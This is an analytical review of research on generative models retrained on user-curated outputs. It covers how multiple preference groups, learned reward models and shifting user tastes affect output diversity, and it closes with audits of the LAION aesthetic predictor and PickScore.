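κ_1 = e^−(Δ_1 − 2ε)

is then the most weight that group 1 can give an image in group 2's region, relative to one in its own. κ_2 is defined the same way with the groups swapped. If all other images die out and the share of region 1 settles at a value a between 0 and 1, then

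(q − κ_1)/(1 − κ_1) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ_2)

As leakage goes to zero, both limits approach q. In the airplanes-and-frogs example, κ is e^−5, or 0.0067, so a group that makes 10% of the choices ends up with between 9.4% and 10.1% of the output.

If favourites had a reward of 1 instead of 5, κ would be 0.37 and the lower limit would drop below zero, so the bound would no longer guarantee that the minority's class survives. In the exact solution to this two-class case, any group making fewer than 27% of the choices would lose its class. The researcher's choice of γ can therefore determine whether a minority's class survives.

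### The bargaining interpretation

The researchers also describe the long-run mixture as a bargain. In a weighted Nash bargaining solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over a fallback, with each gain raised to the power of that party's weight. Here, each group's fallback is a model that produces only the other group's favourites. If a share α of the output goes to group 1's favourites, the gains are proportional to α and 1 − α, so the product is proportional to

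α^q · (1 − α)^(1 − q)

This is highest at α = q, which is also where the loop settles when leakage vanishes.

The size of each group's gain cancels out, so the solution would be the same if frog users cared ten times as much about frogs. The researchers set the bargaining weights to q, so getting q back is not independent evidence that the outcome is fair.

The theorem also considers only mixtures of the two groups' favourites. Suppose the groups are equally large and both give boats a reward of 3. A model that made only boats would give each group an average reward of 3, compared with 2.5 from half airplanes and half frogs. Yet the loop eliminates the boats. With very many candidates, it settles where

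(average of e^r_1)^q · (average of e^r_2)^(1 − q)

is highest, and e^5 is more than seven times e^3. Both groups would have to give boats more than about 4.3 for boats to survive. The researchers' theorem about two regions rules out such compromises by assuming that everything outside the regions loses ground in every round. They say that a compromise which gains ground should be treated as another region.

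Compromises did appear in their toy experiment with points in a plane, where the reward fell with squared distance from each group's favourite point. Two clusters survived when the favourites were far apart, but merged when the distance between the favourites was less than about 2.

Class probabilities prevent this kind of compromise because they add up to 1, so no image can score above 50% for both airplane and frog. Learned preference models have no such limit, and one image can score highly on all of them. Replacing the classifier therefore changes whether a compromise is possible, as well as how realistic the reward is.

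### One class per group

The classifier experiment ran for 25 rounds with the same kind of generator and classifier as the airplane experiment, and the simulated users again kept one image in twenty. Each group's reward was γ times the probability of its own target class.

The researchers measured the results partly by FID. To calculate it, a network trained to recognise objects turns each image into a list of features. With m for the average features and S for their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the distance between the real and generated sets is

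FID = |m_real − m_gen|² + trace[S_real + S_gen − 2(S_real · S_gen)^½]

Lower is better, and missing classes raise it, as in the airplane experiment.

Entropy measures how evenly the images are spread across the ten classes. It is the sum of −p_i · ln(p_i), where p_i is the share of images in class i. Entropy is 0 if every image belongs to the same class, and ln 10, or about 2.303, if all ten classes are equally common. The last column below shows e raised to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

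| Groups, equally large | FID | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 1.357 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 1.670 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 1.687 | 5.4 |

The paper also reports the KL divergence from an equal mix of classes, but this adds no evidence beyond the entropy. The divergence is the sum of p_i · ln(p_i/0.1), which equals ln 10 minus the entropy. For two groups, that gives 2.303 − 1.098 = 1.205, and the paper reports 1.204. The other rows match just as closely.

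More groups preserved more classes largely because the researchers gave each group a different favourite. FID improved at least partly for the same reason. The experiment shows that a real generator can keep serving several groups over 25 rounds, but it doesn't show that users' tastes differ in a way that would preserve variety.

The model also retained more classes than the theory predicts. Two equal groups should end up with two classes and an entropy of 0.693. With γ = 5, very many candidates and a perfect classifier, the other eight classes would fall from 80% of the output to 5% after one round. The paper gives neither γ nor K for this experiment, so they may have remained because the reward was weaker. Errors by the generator could also have contributed, as could errors by the classifier, which supplied both the rewards and the class counts.

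### When the groups are unequal

With unequal groups, the model lost far more variety than predicted. When the smaller group made 10%, 20% and 30% of the choices, the entropies were 0.010, 0.113 and 0.036, compared with 0.33, 0.50 and 0.61 if the class mix had followed q. The reported entropies mean that the most common class made up at least 99.87%, 97.6% and 99.4% of the images.

The paper describes this as partial collapse towards the dominant preference, and says that curation effectively serves a single objective when q is close to 0 or 1. This does not explain the gap, because a share of 30% is not close to 0, and if leakage is low, the bound implies that even a 10% group should keep nearly 10% of the output. In the researchers' toy experiments, the mixture did follow q.

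The number of candidates could be part of the explanation, because the bound assumes very many. A minority user can pick an airplane only if one appears among the K candidates, and when airplanes are rare, the probability of that is about K times their share. If minority users always pick an airplane when they see one, the airplane share is multiplied by about qK in each round, so it shrinks when q is below 1/K. The table gives the long-run share of the minority's class if both groups always pick their favourite when they see it.

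| Candidates per choice | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 30% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 32% |
| 20 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Very many | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

With pairs, the majority always takes over eventually. That would fit the first three results, but not the entropy of 0.791 that the paper reports for q = 40%. An entropy above 0.693 requires at least three classes, whereas with pairs the most common class would have made up more than 99% of the images after 25 rounds. K also can't be inferred from the fraction of images kept, one in twenty, because in a separate toy test the researchers kept the same fraction (2,500 of 50,000 samples) at every K from 16 to 1,024.

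Strong leakage could also eliminate a minority group's class. With very many candidates, however, a group making 30% of the choices would lose its class only if its reward for that class exceeded its reward for the other group's class by less than about 0.85. The airplane experiment used a γ of 5.

Chance may account for some of the pattern. Entropy was lower with a 10% minority than with no minority at all, and lower at 30% than at 20%, which no version of the theory predicts. The table gives one value per setting, with no estimate of how much results vary between runs. FID improved steadily from 100.0 with one group to 83.2 with a 30% minority, although the class mix hardly changed, so the improvement must reflect something else, perhaps greater variety within the dominant class.

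### Learned preference models on the same images

The researchers then replaced the classifier with PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, all trained on people's judgments of images. They kept the generator, the number of rounds and the number of images the same. They tried each model alone, then in equal pairs, then all three together.

| Rewards, equally weighted | FID with classifier rewards | FID with learned preference models |
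|---|---|---|
| One | 100.0 | about 60 to 72 |
| Two | 77.6 | about 52 to 58 |
| Three | 64.2 | about 44 |

Under both kinds of reward, mixing more rewards gave a better FID, so this result does not depend on giving each group its own CIFAR-10 class. However, a single learned model harmed FID less than two class rewards together, probably because a class reward directly favours one class over the other nine, whereas a learned preference model can give high scores to several. The strength of selection may also have differed, since the three models produce scores on different scales. Without separate adjustments, selection would be strongest under the model with the widest spread of scores, even if the number of choices were the same for each model.

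It is also unclear what the learned models' scores measured. PickScore and ImageReward were trained on people's comparisons of images for the same text prompt, and they score an image together with its prompt. The CIFAR-10 generator has no prompts, and the researchers did not report what text they supplied. A phrase such as "a photo of an airplane" could have made PickScore act much like the airplane classifier. An empty prompt would have avoided that but would have been unlike the models' training data. This problem does not arise for the aesthetic predictor, which needs only an image.

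All three preference models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software must enlarge a CIFAR-10 image sevenfold in each direction, which makes it blurry and quite unlike the detailed images that people judged for the training data. The researchers don't compare the models' predictions with people's choices among these small images, and good predictions on ordinary images would not show that the models predict those choices well. Replacing the classifier with these models tests whether the loop behaves similarly under more complicated rewards, but gives little information about what people would select.

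A better FID may also reflect weaker selection. When three models disagree, their picks partly cancel out, and the next model stays closer to the original. Picking images at random would preserve the original mix even better, but would not serve anyone's preferences. Researchers could separate the benefit of several tastes from the effect of weaker selection by comparing runs that reach the same average reward, much as the film-review experiments compared methods at the same KL divergence.

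The researchers also tracked how much each model's scores varied across the generated images. Variation in aesthetic scores was best preserved when the aesthetic predictor was one of the rewards used in curation. With only PickScore and ImageReward, it shrank to roughly its level with a single reward. The researchers attribute this to leakage, but their theorem on variance covers only rewards used in curation. PickScore and ImageReward may instead have given higher scores to images of similar aesthetic quality.

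### Helpfulness and safety

In the first text experiments, two simulated user groups wanted outputs of different lengths. A simple rule set the reward to minus the number of words by which an output missed the target length. After 20 rounds of retraining a small GPT-2 model, output lengths varied more when the two targets were further apart.

A more realistic experiment combined both kinds of reward. The researchers retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds, with 500 continuations generated in each. Helpfulness scores came from ArmoRM, a learned preference model. The safety reward was 1 minus the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, assigned to "unsafe".

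Curating for either helpfulness or safety alone lowered the other score. An equal mixture of the two kept both scores competitive. About 60% of the word pairs in its outputs were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under either reward alone. Perplexity on held-out text rose to about 6 with the mixture, compared with 8 or 9 under either reward alone.

This is useful evidence that mixing the rewards slows the decline in the quality and variety of text. But the average scores do not show how the model balanced the two goals. It could have written responses that were both helpful and safe, or alternated between very helpful unsafe ones and very safe unhelpful ones. Most users would much prefer the first, which would be a compromise like the boats, to the second, which would be a mixture like the one in the theorem.

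### Other ways for tastes to combine

Zhao and colleagues also let raters differ, but they treat the differences as random variation around a shared reward. A rater's score for an image is r(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is a deviation drawn separately for each candidate. With very many candidates, the loop depends only on the average weight:

Q(x) = e^r(x) · (average of e^ε(x))

Without real data, only the images with the highest Q remain. This can favour images that raters disagree about. Suppose half of the raters score an image 2 above its shared reward and half score it 2 below. The average of e^2 and e^−2 is 3.76, or about e^1.3, so the disagreement has the same effect as adding 1.3 to every rater's reward. A divisive image can therefore replace one that everybody likes moderately.

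The model draws deviations separately for each candidate, so a rater who loves one airplane may dislike the next, and there are no groups with lasting tastes. If 60% of deviations favour airplanes and 40% favour frogs, airplanes have the higher average weight and frogs disappear from the output. If the same tastes instead belong to two groups that take turns, frogs keep about 40% of the output.

Zhao and colleagues ran no experiments, but they derived a bound on how far a slightly wrong reward can shift the loop's output when some of the training data is real. With pairs and two-thirds real data, a reward that is wrong by at most 0.1 on every image can shift at most 5% of the output, however long the loop runs. Once the error reaches 2, the bound allows any shift. Replacing a class reward that runs from 0 to 5 could easily change the reward by more than 2.

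Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, give two parties different roles. A model's owner selects outputs first, and a new model trains on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, and its picks join the dataset. Each party has one fixed reward. The theorems describe three outcomes:

- If both parties have the same favourites, the loop collapses onto them.
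- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they share no favourites, only the owner's survive, and the public influences which of those remain.

The owner's advantage depends on how the public's picks feed back into training. The analysis assumes that the next model exactly matches the owner's selection. If the public's picks instead made up the whole pool for the next round, then with very many candidates, each round would multiply an image's probability by e^(r_owner + r_public), up to a constant. The order in which the owner and the public select would not matter, and the images with the highest combined reward would come to dominate.

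In an experiment with GPT-2, the owner and the public preferred different response lengths. When their preferred ranges did not overlap, responses settled at around 4 words. The paper gives the owner's range as 1 to 3 words in one place and 3 to 4 in another, and the public's as 5 to 6. If the owner wanted 3 to 4 words, the result fits the theorem, because 4 is the length in the owner's range closest to the public's. If the owner wanted 1 to 3, responses settled at a length that neither preferred.

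Falahati and colleagues also argue that no recursive curation based on the choice rule can preserve both parties' separate favourites, give them equal influence and reach the same result from any starting model. But turn-taking can do all three in a simple case: if two equal groups each have one favourite class and see very many candidates, the loop reaches an even split from any starting mix that contains both classes. So the theorem cannot cover every way of combining tastes.

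The next table applies the different models to the same rewards. The first party gives airplanes 5, boats 3 and frogs 0, and the second gives them 0, 3 and 5. The first party makes 60% of the choices in the first row, supplies 60% of the tastes in the second, and is the owner in the last two. All rows assume a very large number of candidates and no real data.

| How tastes combine | What the model produces in the long run |
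|---|---|
| Groups take turns choosing | 60% airplanes, 40% frogs |
| Tastes vary randomly from image to image | Only airplanes |
| Owner selects, then the public, under the published theorem | Only airplanes |
| Owner selects, then the public, and only the public's picks continue | Only boats |

Falahati (2026) covers both turn-taking and sequential curation in the thesis *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, and likewise concludes that the outcome depends on how preferences are combined. To apply any of these results to a platform, researchers would have to know who chooses, in what order and from how many candidates. Midjourney's users choose separately, which resembles turn-taking, but they see only four images at a time. If two groups had firmly opposed tastes in bathroom design, and the smaller one made less than about a quarter of the choices, its favourite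 style would eventually disappear.

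## Simulated tastes that change with the model's output

In the retraining loops described so far, simulated users kept the same tastes however much the model changed. Wei and colleagues instead shift the users' tastes slightly toward the model's output after each round of retraining. The model and the users therefore influence each other, and Wei and colleagues study where both end up.

### How the simulated taste moves

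The researchers rescale the classifier's ten probabilities for an image x into a feature vector, φ(x), whose squared entries add up to 1. A second vector, w, holds one weight per class and stands for the taste of the whole user population. The reward is the inner product of the two:

r(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ = the sum over classes of w_i · φ_i(x)

The choice rule then uses τ · r(x), where τ is the sharpness of choice. After each round, tastes follow the new model's output:

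w_next = (1 − β) · w_now + β · (average φ of the new model's images)

The adaptation rate β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose users like only airplanes, so the airplane weight is 1 and the rest are 0. If the model now makes 20% airplanes and 80% frogs, then with β = 0.1 the airplane weight falls to 0.92 and the frog weight rises to 0.08.

### Without real data, the start decides

If the model trains only on curated images, the loop has many possible resting points, including one for each item where the model makes only that item and users like only that item. In the main theory, an "item" is a whole category of output, such as airplanes. The resting point the loop reaches depends on where it starts.

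The proof works by showing that a strong lead is self-reinforcing. Suppose airplanes already dominate the output and w is close to the airplane features. Airplanes then have a clear reward advantage over every rival, so curation shrinks the rivals' share. The few rivals left can hardly change users' tastes, so the next round starts with an even stronger lead.

However, the theorem requires a very large lead. With clearly separate classes, τ = 5 and very many candidates, it applies only if airplanes start above 87.5% of the output. If users choose from pairs, airplanes must start above 99.99%. The experiments start at about 10%, so the theorem does not cover them.

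The adaptation rate β can determine which item comes to dominate, as well as how quickly. Wei and colleagues state the result more broadly in their introduction, where any item "even slightly preferred" eventually dominates, but this can fail when tastes change quickly. Suppose a model makes 10% airplanes and 90% frogs, and users have a weight of 0.55 for airplanes and 0.45 for frogs. With τ = 5 and very many candidates, airplanes rise to 15% after one round. If β is 0.01, users still prefer airplanes at that point, and airplanes go on to take over. If β is 0.3, users have already come to prefer frogs after seeing so many of them. The frog weight is now higher by 0.14, and frogs take over.

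### With enough real data, one outcome

Real data can remove this dependence on the start. The argument compares two copies of the loop that begin with different models and different tastes. Both copies receive the same real data in every round, which pulls them together, while curation can push them apart. If the pull always outweighs the push, the update is a contraction, meaning that each round brings the copies closer by at least a fixed factor, and every start leads to the same end state. The paper proves this under the condition

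(1 − s) · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where s is the real-data share, L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) limits how much curation can magnify a difference between models, and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ) does the same for a difference in tastes.

These limits are very large for decisive users. At τ = 5, L_p + 2L_w is about 10.7 billion, so the condition allows less than one synthetic image in ten billion. In the image experiment below, the run that tests this theorem uses training sets of 5,000 images, one in ten of them synthetic. For the condition to allow that much synthetic data, τ would have to be below 0.15, and a user who cares only about airplanes would then choose an airplane over a frog just 54% of the time. Even if users chose at random, the condition would require more than 83% real data, although any amount would be enough in that case.

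Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are worst-case values. An idealised case gives a better idea of how much real data is enough. Take ten clearly separate classes, very many candidates, τ = 5 and a reference set with equal numbers of each class. At a resting point, users' weights must match the output mix. If one class has a share a and the other nine have b = (1 − a)/9 each, the curated share of the leading class is

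c = a · e^(5(a − b)) / [a · e^(5(a − b)) + 1 − a]

and the mix stays put only if 1 − s = (a − 0.1)/(c − 0.1). The right-hand side never drops below about 0.43. (Resting points with several leading classes need even more synthetic data.) So above roughly 57% real data, the even mix is the only resting point. With half real data, there are also lopsided ones in which a single class holds about 50% of the output, and the users' initial favourite can decide which class that is.

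### The runs on images and news

For the main experiment, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a flow model and a ResNet-56 classifier with an accuracy of at least 93%. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, simulated users kept 5,000, and the model trained briefly on a set of 5,000. The researchers set τ to 5 and β to 0.01, with unlimited candidates. They repeated the experiment with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and with GPT-2 on AG News, a set of news texts in four classes. For the text experiment, a classifier based on the language model BERT supplied the features.

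| Generator | Users' first favourite | Real data | Rounds | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model | Airplanes | None | 20 | More than 95% airplanes |
| Flow model | Cats | None | 20 | Mostly cats |
| Flow model | Airplanes | 50% | 20 | About 50% airplanes |
| Flow model | Airplanes or cats | 90% | 20 | Close to even |
| Diffusion model | Airplanes | None | 10 | 58–59% airplanes in three runs |
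| GPT-2 | Sports | None | 10 | More than 90% sports |

GPT-2 behaved similarly when users started out preferring science and technology. The diffusion model moved more slowly than the flow model. The researchers attribute this to its images becoming blurrier with each round, which lowered the classifier's confidence.

All these runs were slower than the theory predicts. With unlimited candidates and exact copying, airplanes would reach 94% after one round. One likely reason for the gap is that the flow model's first batch contained only about 1,000 airplanes, so if users could keep each image only once, airplanes could make up at most 20% of the first 5,000 picks.

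### How much the tastes moved

With β = 0.01, 82% of the initial taste (0.99^20) remains after 20 rounds, whatever the model produces. In the run that ended with 95% airplanes, users also regained some of the lost airplane weight because they saw more and more airplanes. If the airplane share rose steadily and the classifier was sure of every image, the airplane weight fell from 1 to about 0.92.

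This small change made the takeover slightly slower than it would have been with fixed tastes, because it reduced an airplane's advantage over any other class in the choice rule from 5 at the start to about 4.6 by round 20. The run nearly repeats the fixed-preference airplane experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, which also used a multiplier of 5. Wei and colleagues note that w evolved similarly at every real-data share they tried, and conclude that the real-data share, not the change in w, caused the differences in output.

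For the runs with 90% real data, the paper reports that the airplane start and the cat start reach a similar equilibrium, consistent with the theorem. Both mixes are fairly even because 90% of the training data is even, and they would be so even if users' tastes were permanent. The two populations' tastes could not have converged in 20 rounds. In the idealised case, the first population still has a weight of about 0.85 for airplanes and 0.02 for cats at that point, and the second has the reverse. The first model makes about 18% airplanes and the second about 18% cats, with every other class at 9%. The loop would have to run far longer for the tastes to converge, since the weight on the original favourite would still be nearly 0.5 after 100 rounds.

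They did test faster adaptation, at β = 0.3 and without real data. Users' preference for airplanes first weakened, because the model was still making many other things, and then recovered as airplanes spread. Airplanes still became dominant, but later. However, that run began with an even mix of classes and the strongest possible preference for one of them, which gives that class a good chance of becoming dominant at any β. A weak preference for one class when another has a large majority, as in the example with 90% frogs, would have been a harder test of whether changing tastes alter the outcome.

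### What class features can express

A confident classifier gives almost all the probability to one class, so φ(x) is close to a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In one of the paper's illustrations, the airplane entry for a typical airplane is 0.999 and no other entry exceeds 0.021. The reward for a clear picture is therefore roughly the weight of its class, and we can't infer from a user's new taste for airplanes whether they will like ships, birds or anything else. People's tastes tend to be more connected. Someone who comes to enjoy bright colours may like them in pictures of both frogs and trucks. The paper also sketches but does not test a version with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, in which a taste for vivid sunsets lowers the reward of monochrome pictures.

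Rescaling the probabilities can, oddly, give an ambiguous image a higher reward than a clear one. In another illustration, a user has weights of 0.83 for airplanes and 0.55 for ships. A clear airplane gets a reward of 0.84. An image that the classifier splits evenly between the two classes has a feature of 0.71 for each and gets 0.98. The user therefore prefers the split image to a clear picture of either class, whether the split image shows a seaplane or a blur. With plain probabilities, it would get 0.69, less than a clear airplane.

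As with fixed tastes, images with identical features get the same reward, so if jets and biplanes all have the features of a perfect airplane, curation leaves their ratio unchanged. The stability theorem excludes this case by requiring different items to have different features, and a corollary shows that stability fails without that requirement. Treating each class as one item avoids the problem, but then the theorem doesn't address variety within a class. A result of "more than 95% airplanes" could mean a wide range of aircraft or thousands of near-copies of one.

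The update rule also implies that people who see an even mix for long enough end up weighting all ten classes equally. In the long run, then, real data keeps the output varied partly by removing users' preferences. This hardly gives people what they originally wanted, though a platform might still count it as success.

### Choosing which real data to add

Wei and colleagues use their theory to design a reference set that protects chosen classes at low cost. For clearly separate classes, their condition for protecting frogs at 8% is simple:

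s · (frogs' share of the reference set) ≥ 8%

Real frogs alone must make up 8% of the training data, in case the curated images contain none. This minimum holds in every round if the model reproduces its training data, whether or not users' tastes change, so it doesn't depend on the contraction condition under which the paper states it.

The researchers set the cost of a real image at 1 for airplanes and automobiles and between 11 and 30 for the other classes. They then searched for the lowest-cost reference set that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% each, starting with users who liked airplanes.

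| Reference set | Real data | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal classes | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed set met the target with a third less reference data than the equal set that also met it. It did so by using the four protected classes for 97% of its images and automobiles for the rest, with no birds, cats, deer or dogs. Those last four classes were neither protected nor the users' favourite, so in theory they would eventually disappear from the model's output.

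The design worked less well on text. To keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output, the researchers raised the target in their calculation to 40%, because the model had been producing much less of it than the theory predicted. In a run with 90% real data, world news then made up 44% of the reference texts but only 14% of the output. A reference set split equally among the classes, with the same share of real data, reached 12% and cost a quarter less. The floor depends on how well the model reproduces the mix of classes in its training data, and GPT-2 produced uneven classes even when it trained only on an equally split set.

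### Do people come to like what a model shows them?

The paper cites three studies as evidence that models change users' preferences. In the most relevant, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested arguments in favour, some had one that suggested arguments against, and some wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion the other way by a similar amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

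People also accepted more suggestions when the assistant probably agreed with them. The study therefore found both effects in the simulated loop, in which people's views guide their choices and exposure changes those views. But it measured an opinion on only one topic in a single session, and a person can become more positive about social media without coming to prefer the assistant's prose.

The other two studies mainly measured what people wrote. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Neutral essays were 69% more common among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may already have differed from the others. They were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, but found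 them less creative and less in their own voice. This suggests that they would accept the model's style, but not that they had come to share it.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, offered story ideas from GPT-4 to some of 293 writers. The resulting stories were more similar to each other, by about a tenth of the range found among stories written without AI. This is evidence of narrower output, which can happen without any change in taste. The 600 readers who rated the stories said that those by writers with access to five ideas did more to change their expectations of future stories, which is closer to a change in taste. The study did not test whether those readers later chose differently.

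A newer experiment did find that AI images affect later judgments. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 people assess job candidates whose profiles included photographs. Those who had seen profiles with very attractive AI-generated faces later advanced 72.5% of a set of real candidates to an interview, while those who had seen only real faces advanced 77.4% of the same candidates. Perhaps the AI faces raised people's standards, which would roughly fit a taste moving towards the model's output. But the participants were judging candidates, not choosing between images, and Alvero and colleagues say their experiment cannot explain why exposure had this effect.

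Psychologists have long studied the mere exposure effect, in which people like something more because they have encountered it before, as the update rule assumes. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* notes that the effect seems weaker for paintings and drawings, and that overexposure leads to boredom. According to *Headlines win elections*, the effect is reliable at about 10 presentations but can reverse for some kinds of stimuli, especially after 30 or more. In one experiment in *Changing the Tune*, the more often listeners heard music expressing the same emotion, the less they liked it, and after eight presentations they preferred music expressing a contrasting emotion.

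The timing of the ratings may explain part of the disagreement. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that studies finding increased liking usually show the material first and ask for ratings later, while studies finding fatigue ask people to judge continuously. Users who curate a model's output also judge continuously, so their situation is closer to that of the fatigue studies.

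The simulation's main result would change if users got bored of airplanes as the model made more of them. They would start picking the few remaining frogs, and with enough candidates to choose from, the share of frogs could recover. Wei and colleagues discuss other versions of their rule, in which tastes respond less to large gaps or adapt at a varying rate, but in all of them tastes still move towards the model's output.

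None of these studies provides a value for β either. To estimate it, a platform could randomly assign users to models with different output mixes for several weeks, then offer everyone the same sets of images and compare their choices. The comparison would also show whether tastes had moved towards the assigned mix or away from it.

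## Aesthetic and preference scores compared with real users' choices

Researchers have used records of which images people choose to check two kinds of reward: the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model that scores how attractive an image is, and the learned preference models that came after it. Nobody has measured how quickly people's taste in images adapts to what a model shows them.

### How LAION built its aesthetic predictor

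*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a model that predicts how people answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The model was meant to find the most attractive pictures in LAION-5B, an open dataset of more than five billion web images from the non-profit LAION.

CLIP, the network trained to match images with text, first turns an image into a list of features, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on. The predictor then adds them up with different weights:

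score(x) = b + w_1 · f_1(x) + w_2 · f_2(x) + …

Training finds the constant b and the weights w that bring the scores closest to people's ratings. The first version was trained on only 5,000 ratings. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the three collections used to train the commonly used second version.

| Collection | Images | What people rated | Who rated | Median ratings per image |
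|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Photographs in themed online contests | Members of a photography site | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | Images from early image generators | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | Web images containing logos | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Schuhmann also tried more complicated networks, and some of them predicted the ratings slightly better. But he kept the simple formula because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best in "our subjective view".

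The predictor is technically a learned preference model because it was trained on people's ratings, but most of its training images come from contests in which voters judged how well a photograph met a theme, such as skyscapes. The AVA paper reports that contests on unpleasant themes like fear received lower scores, so a 6 in one contest may mean more than a 7 in another. None of the three collections asked people to choose between two images for the same prompt, and the predictor doesn't take a prompt as input. Like the sentiment classifiers, it models one kind of judgment, but researchers use it for another purpose.

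### What scores high, and who did the rating

Schuhmann ran the predictor over 2.37 billion images with English captions. About a quarter scored 5 or more, and the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on that subset. Only 625,000 reached 6.5, a threshold researchers often use for high quality.

Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images that scored above and below 6.5. Captions that mentioned women were in the higher-scoring group more often than expected by chance, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were there less often. In that group, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", about 100 contained "gay" and none contained "non-binary".

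Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Nothing from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or Greek and Roman departments did. On WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western modern art, 208 of Edouard Cortès's 214 paintings reached 6.5, compared with 1 of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. Cityscapes did especially well, but Cortès and one other French painter of city scenes had 376 works that reached 6.5. If all of those are cityscapes, they make up 70% of the 539 cityscapes that did, so one style may account for much of the genre's success.

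The museum result also partly reflects the medium. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, so pictures of objects seem to score low wherever the objects come from. The result depends on the threshold too. At 5, the cut-off for Stable Diffusion's training data, the median cubist painting would pass with 5.50, but the median image from the Islamic department would fail with 4.56.

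Some of these patterns probably come from who the raters were. AVA's photographs and votes come from an English-language site between 2002 and 2012, when most internet users lived in Western countries. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions is closer to ordinary use of an image generator, because users of an image-making bot supplied both the prompts and the ratings (Biderman, *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*). But the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of those ratings. Taylor and colleagues quote the dataset's documentation, which describes the participants as mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts whose taste will "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". The highest-scoring images look more like contest photography than fantasy art, which suggests that AVA had the larger influence.

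These results don't establish that the predictor responds to the people in a picture, because photographs of women may more often be professional portraits. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tests the aesthetic predictor and three learned preference models by altering one attribute within a single image. It concludes that the scores respond to visual fidelity rather than to demographic groups. It also warns that audits based only on generated images can get both the size and the direction of an effect wrong, because generating a new version of a person changes the rendering too. Both audits could be right, because a filter that responds only to fidelity would still change the mix of people in a dataset if web photographs of some groups have higher fidelity than those of others.

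### Testing scores on real choices

Testing a reward against users' choices requires knowing which images they rejected as well as which they picked. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 4.7 million images for *JourneyDB* from Midjourney's public Discord channel, but according to Ferbach and colleagues, the dataset includes only images that users had picked to enlarge. Without the rejected images, nobody can calculate how often a reward would have predicted a user's pick.

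For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected real users' choices through a web app. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. The researchers found users through social media instead of paying crowd workers because they wanted choices from people who cared about the image. In a pilot, they also tried showing four images, or two without the option of a tie, but users agreed with each other more and stayed more engaged with two images and a tie option.

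PickScore was trained on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The test used 500 further choices, each from a different user and prompt. A method earned one point for a correct prediction and half a point if either the user chose a tie or the method predicted one, but not both.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8% |
| CLIP (how well the image matches the prompt) | 60.8% |
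| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | 66.7% |
| People other than the user | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

Random guessing scores more than 50% because Kirstain and colleagues let each method predict a tie when its two scores were close, with the cut-off tuned on separate data. A method that always predicts a tie gets half a point for every clear choice and a full point for every tie, which comes to exactly 56.8% if 68 of the 500 choices were ties. The aesthetic predictor also scored 56.8%, so its best cut-off probably led it to predict a tie for nearly every pair. If so, its scores contained no usable information about which image a user would pick.

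Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman", but it beat people at predicting users' choices by the equivalent of about 12 choices out of 500, and sampling error could move each accuracy figure by about 4 percentage points. The people it was compared with were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who did not know what the user had in mind. PickScore also had the advantage of training on choices from the same app, while ImageReward was trained on other people's rankings of other images. On ImageReward's own test set, the order reverses, with ImageReward at 65.1% and PickScore at 61.6%.

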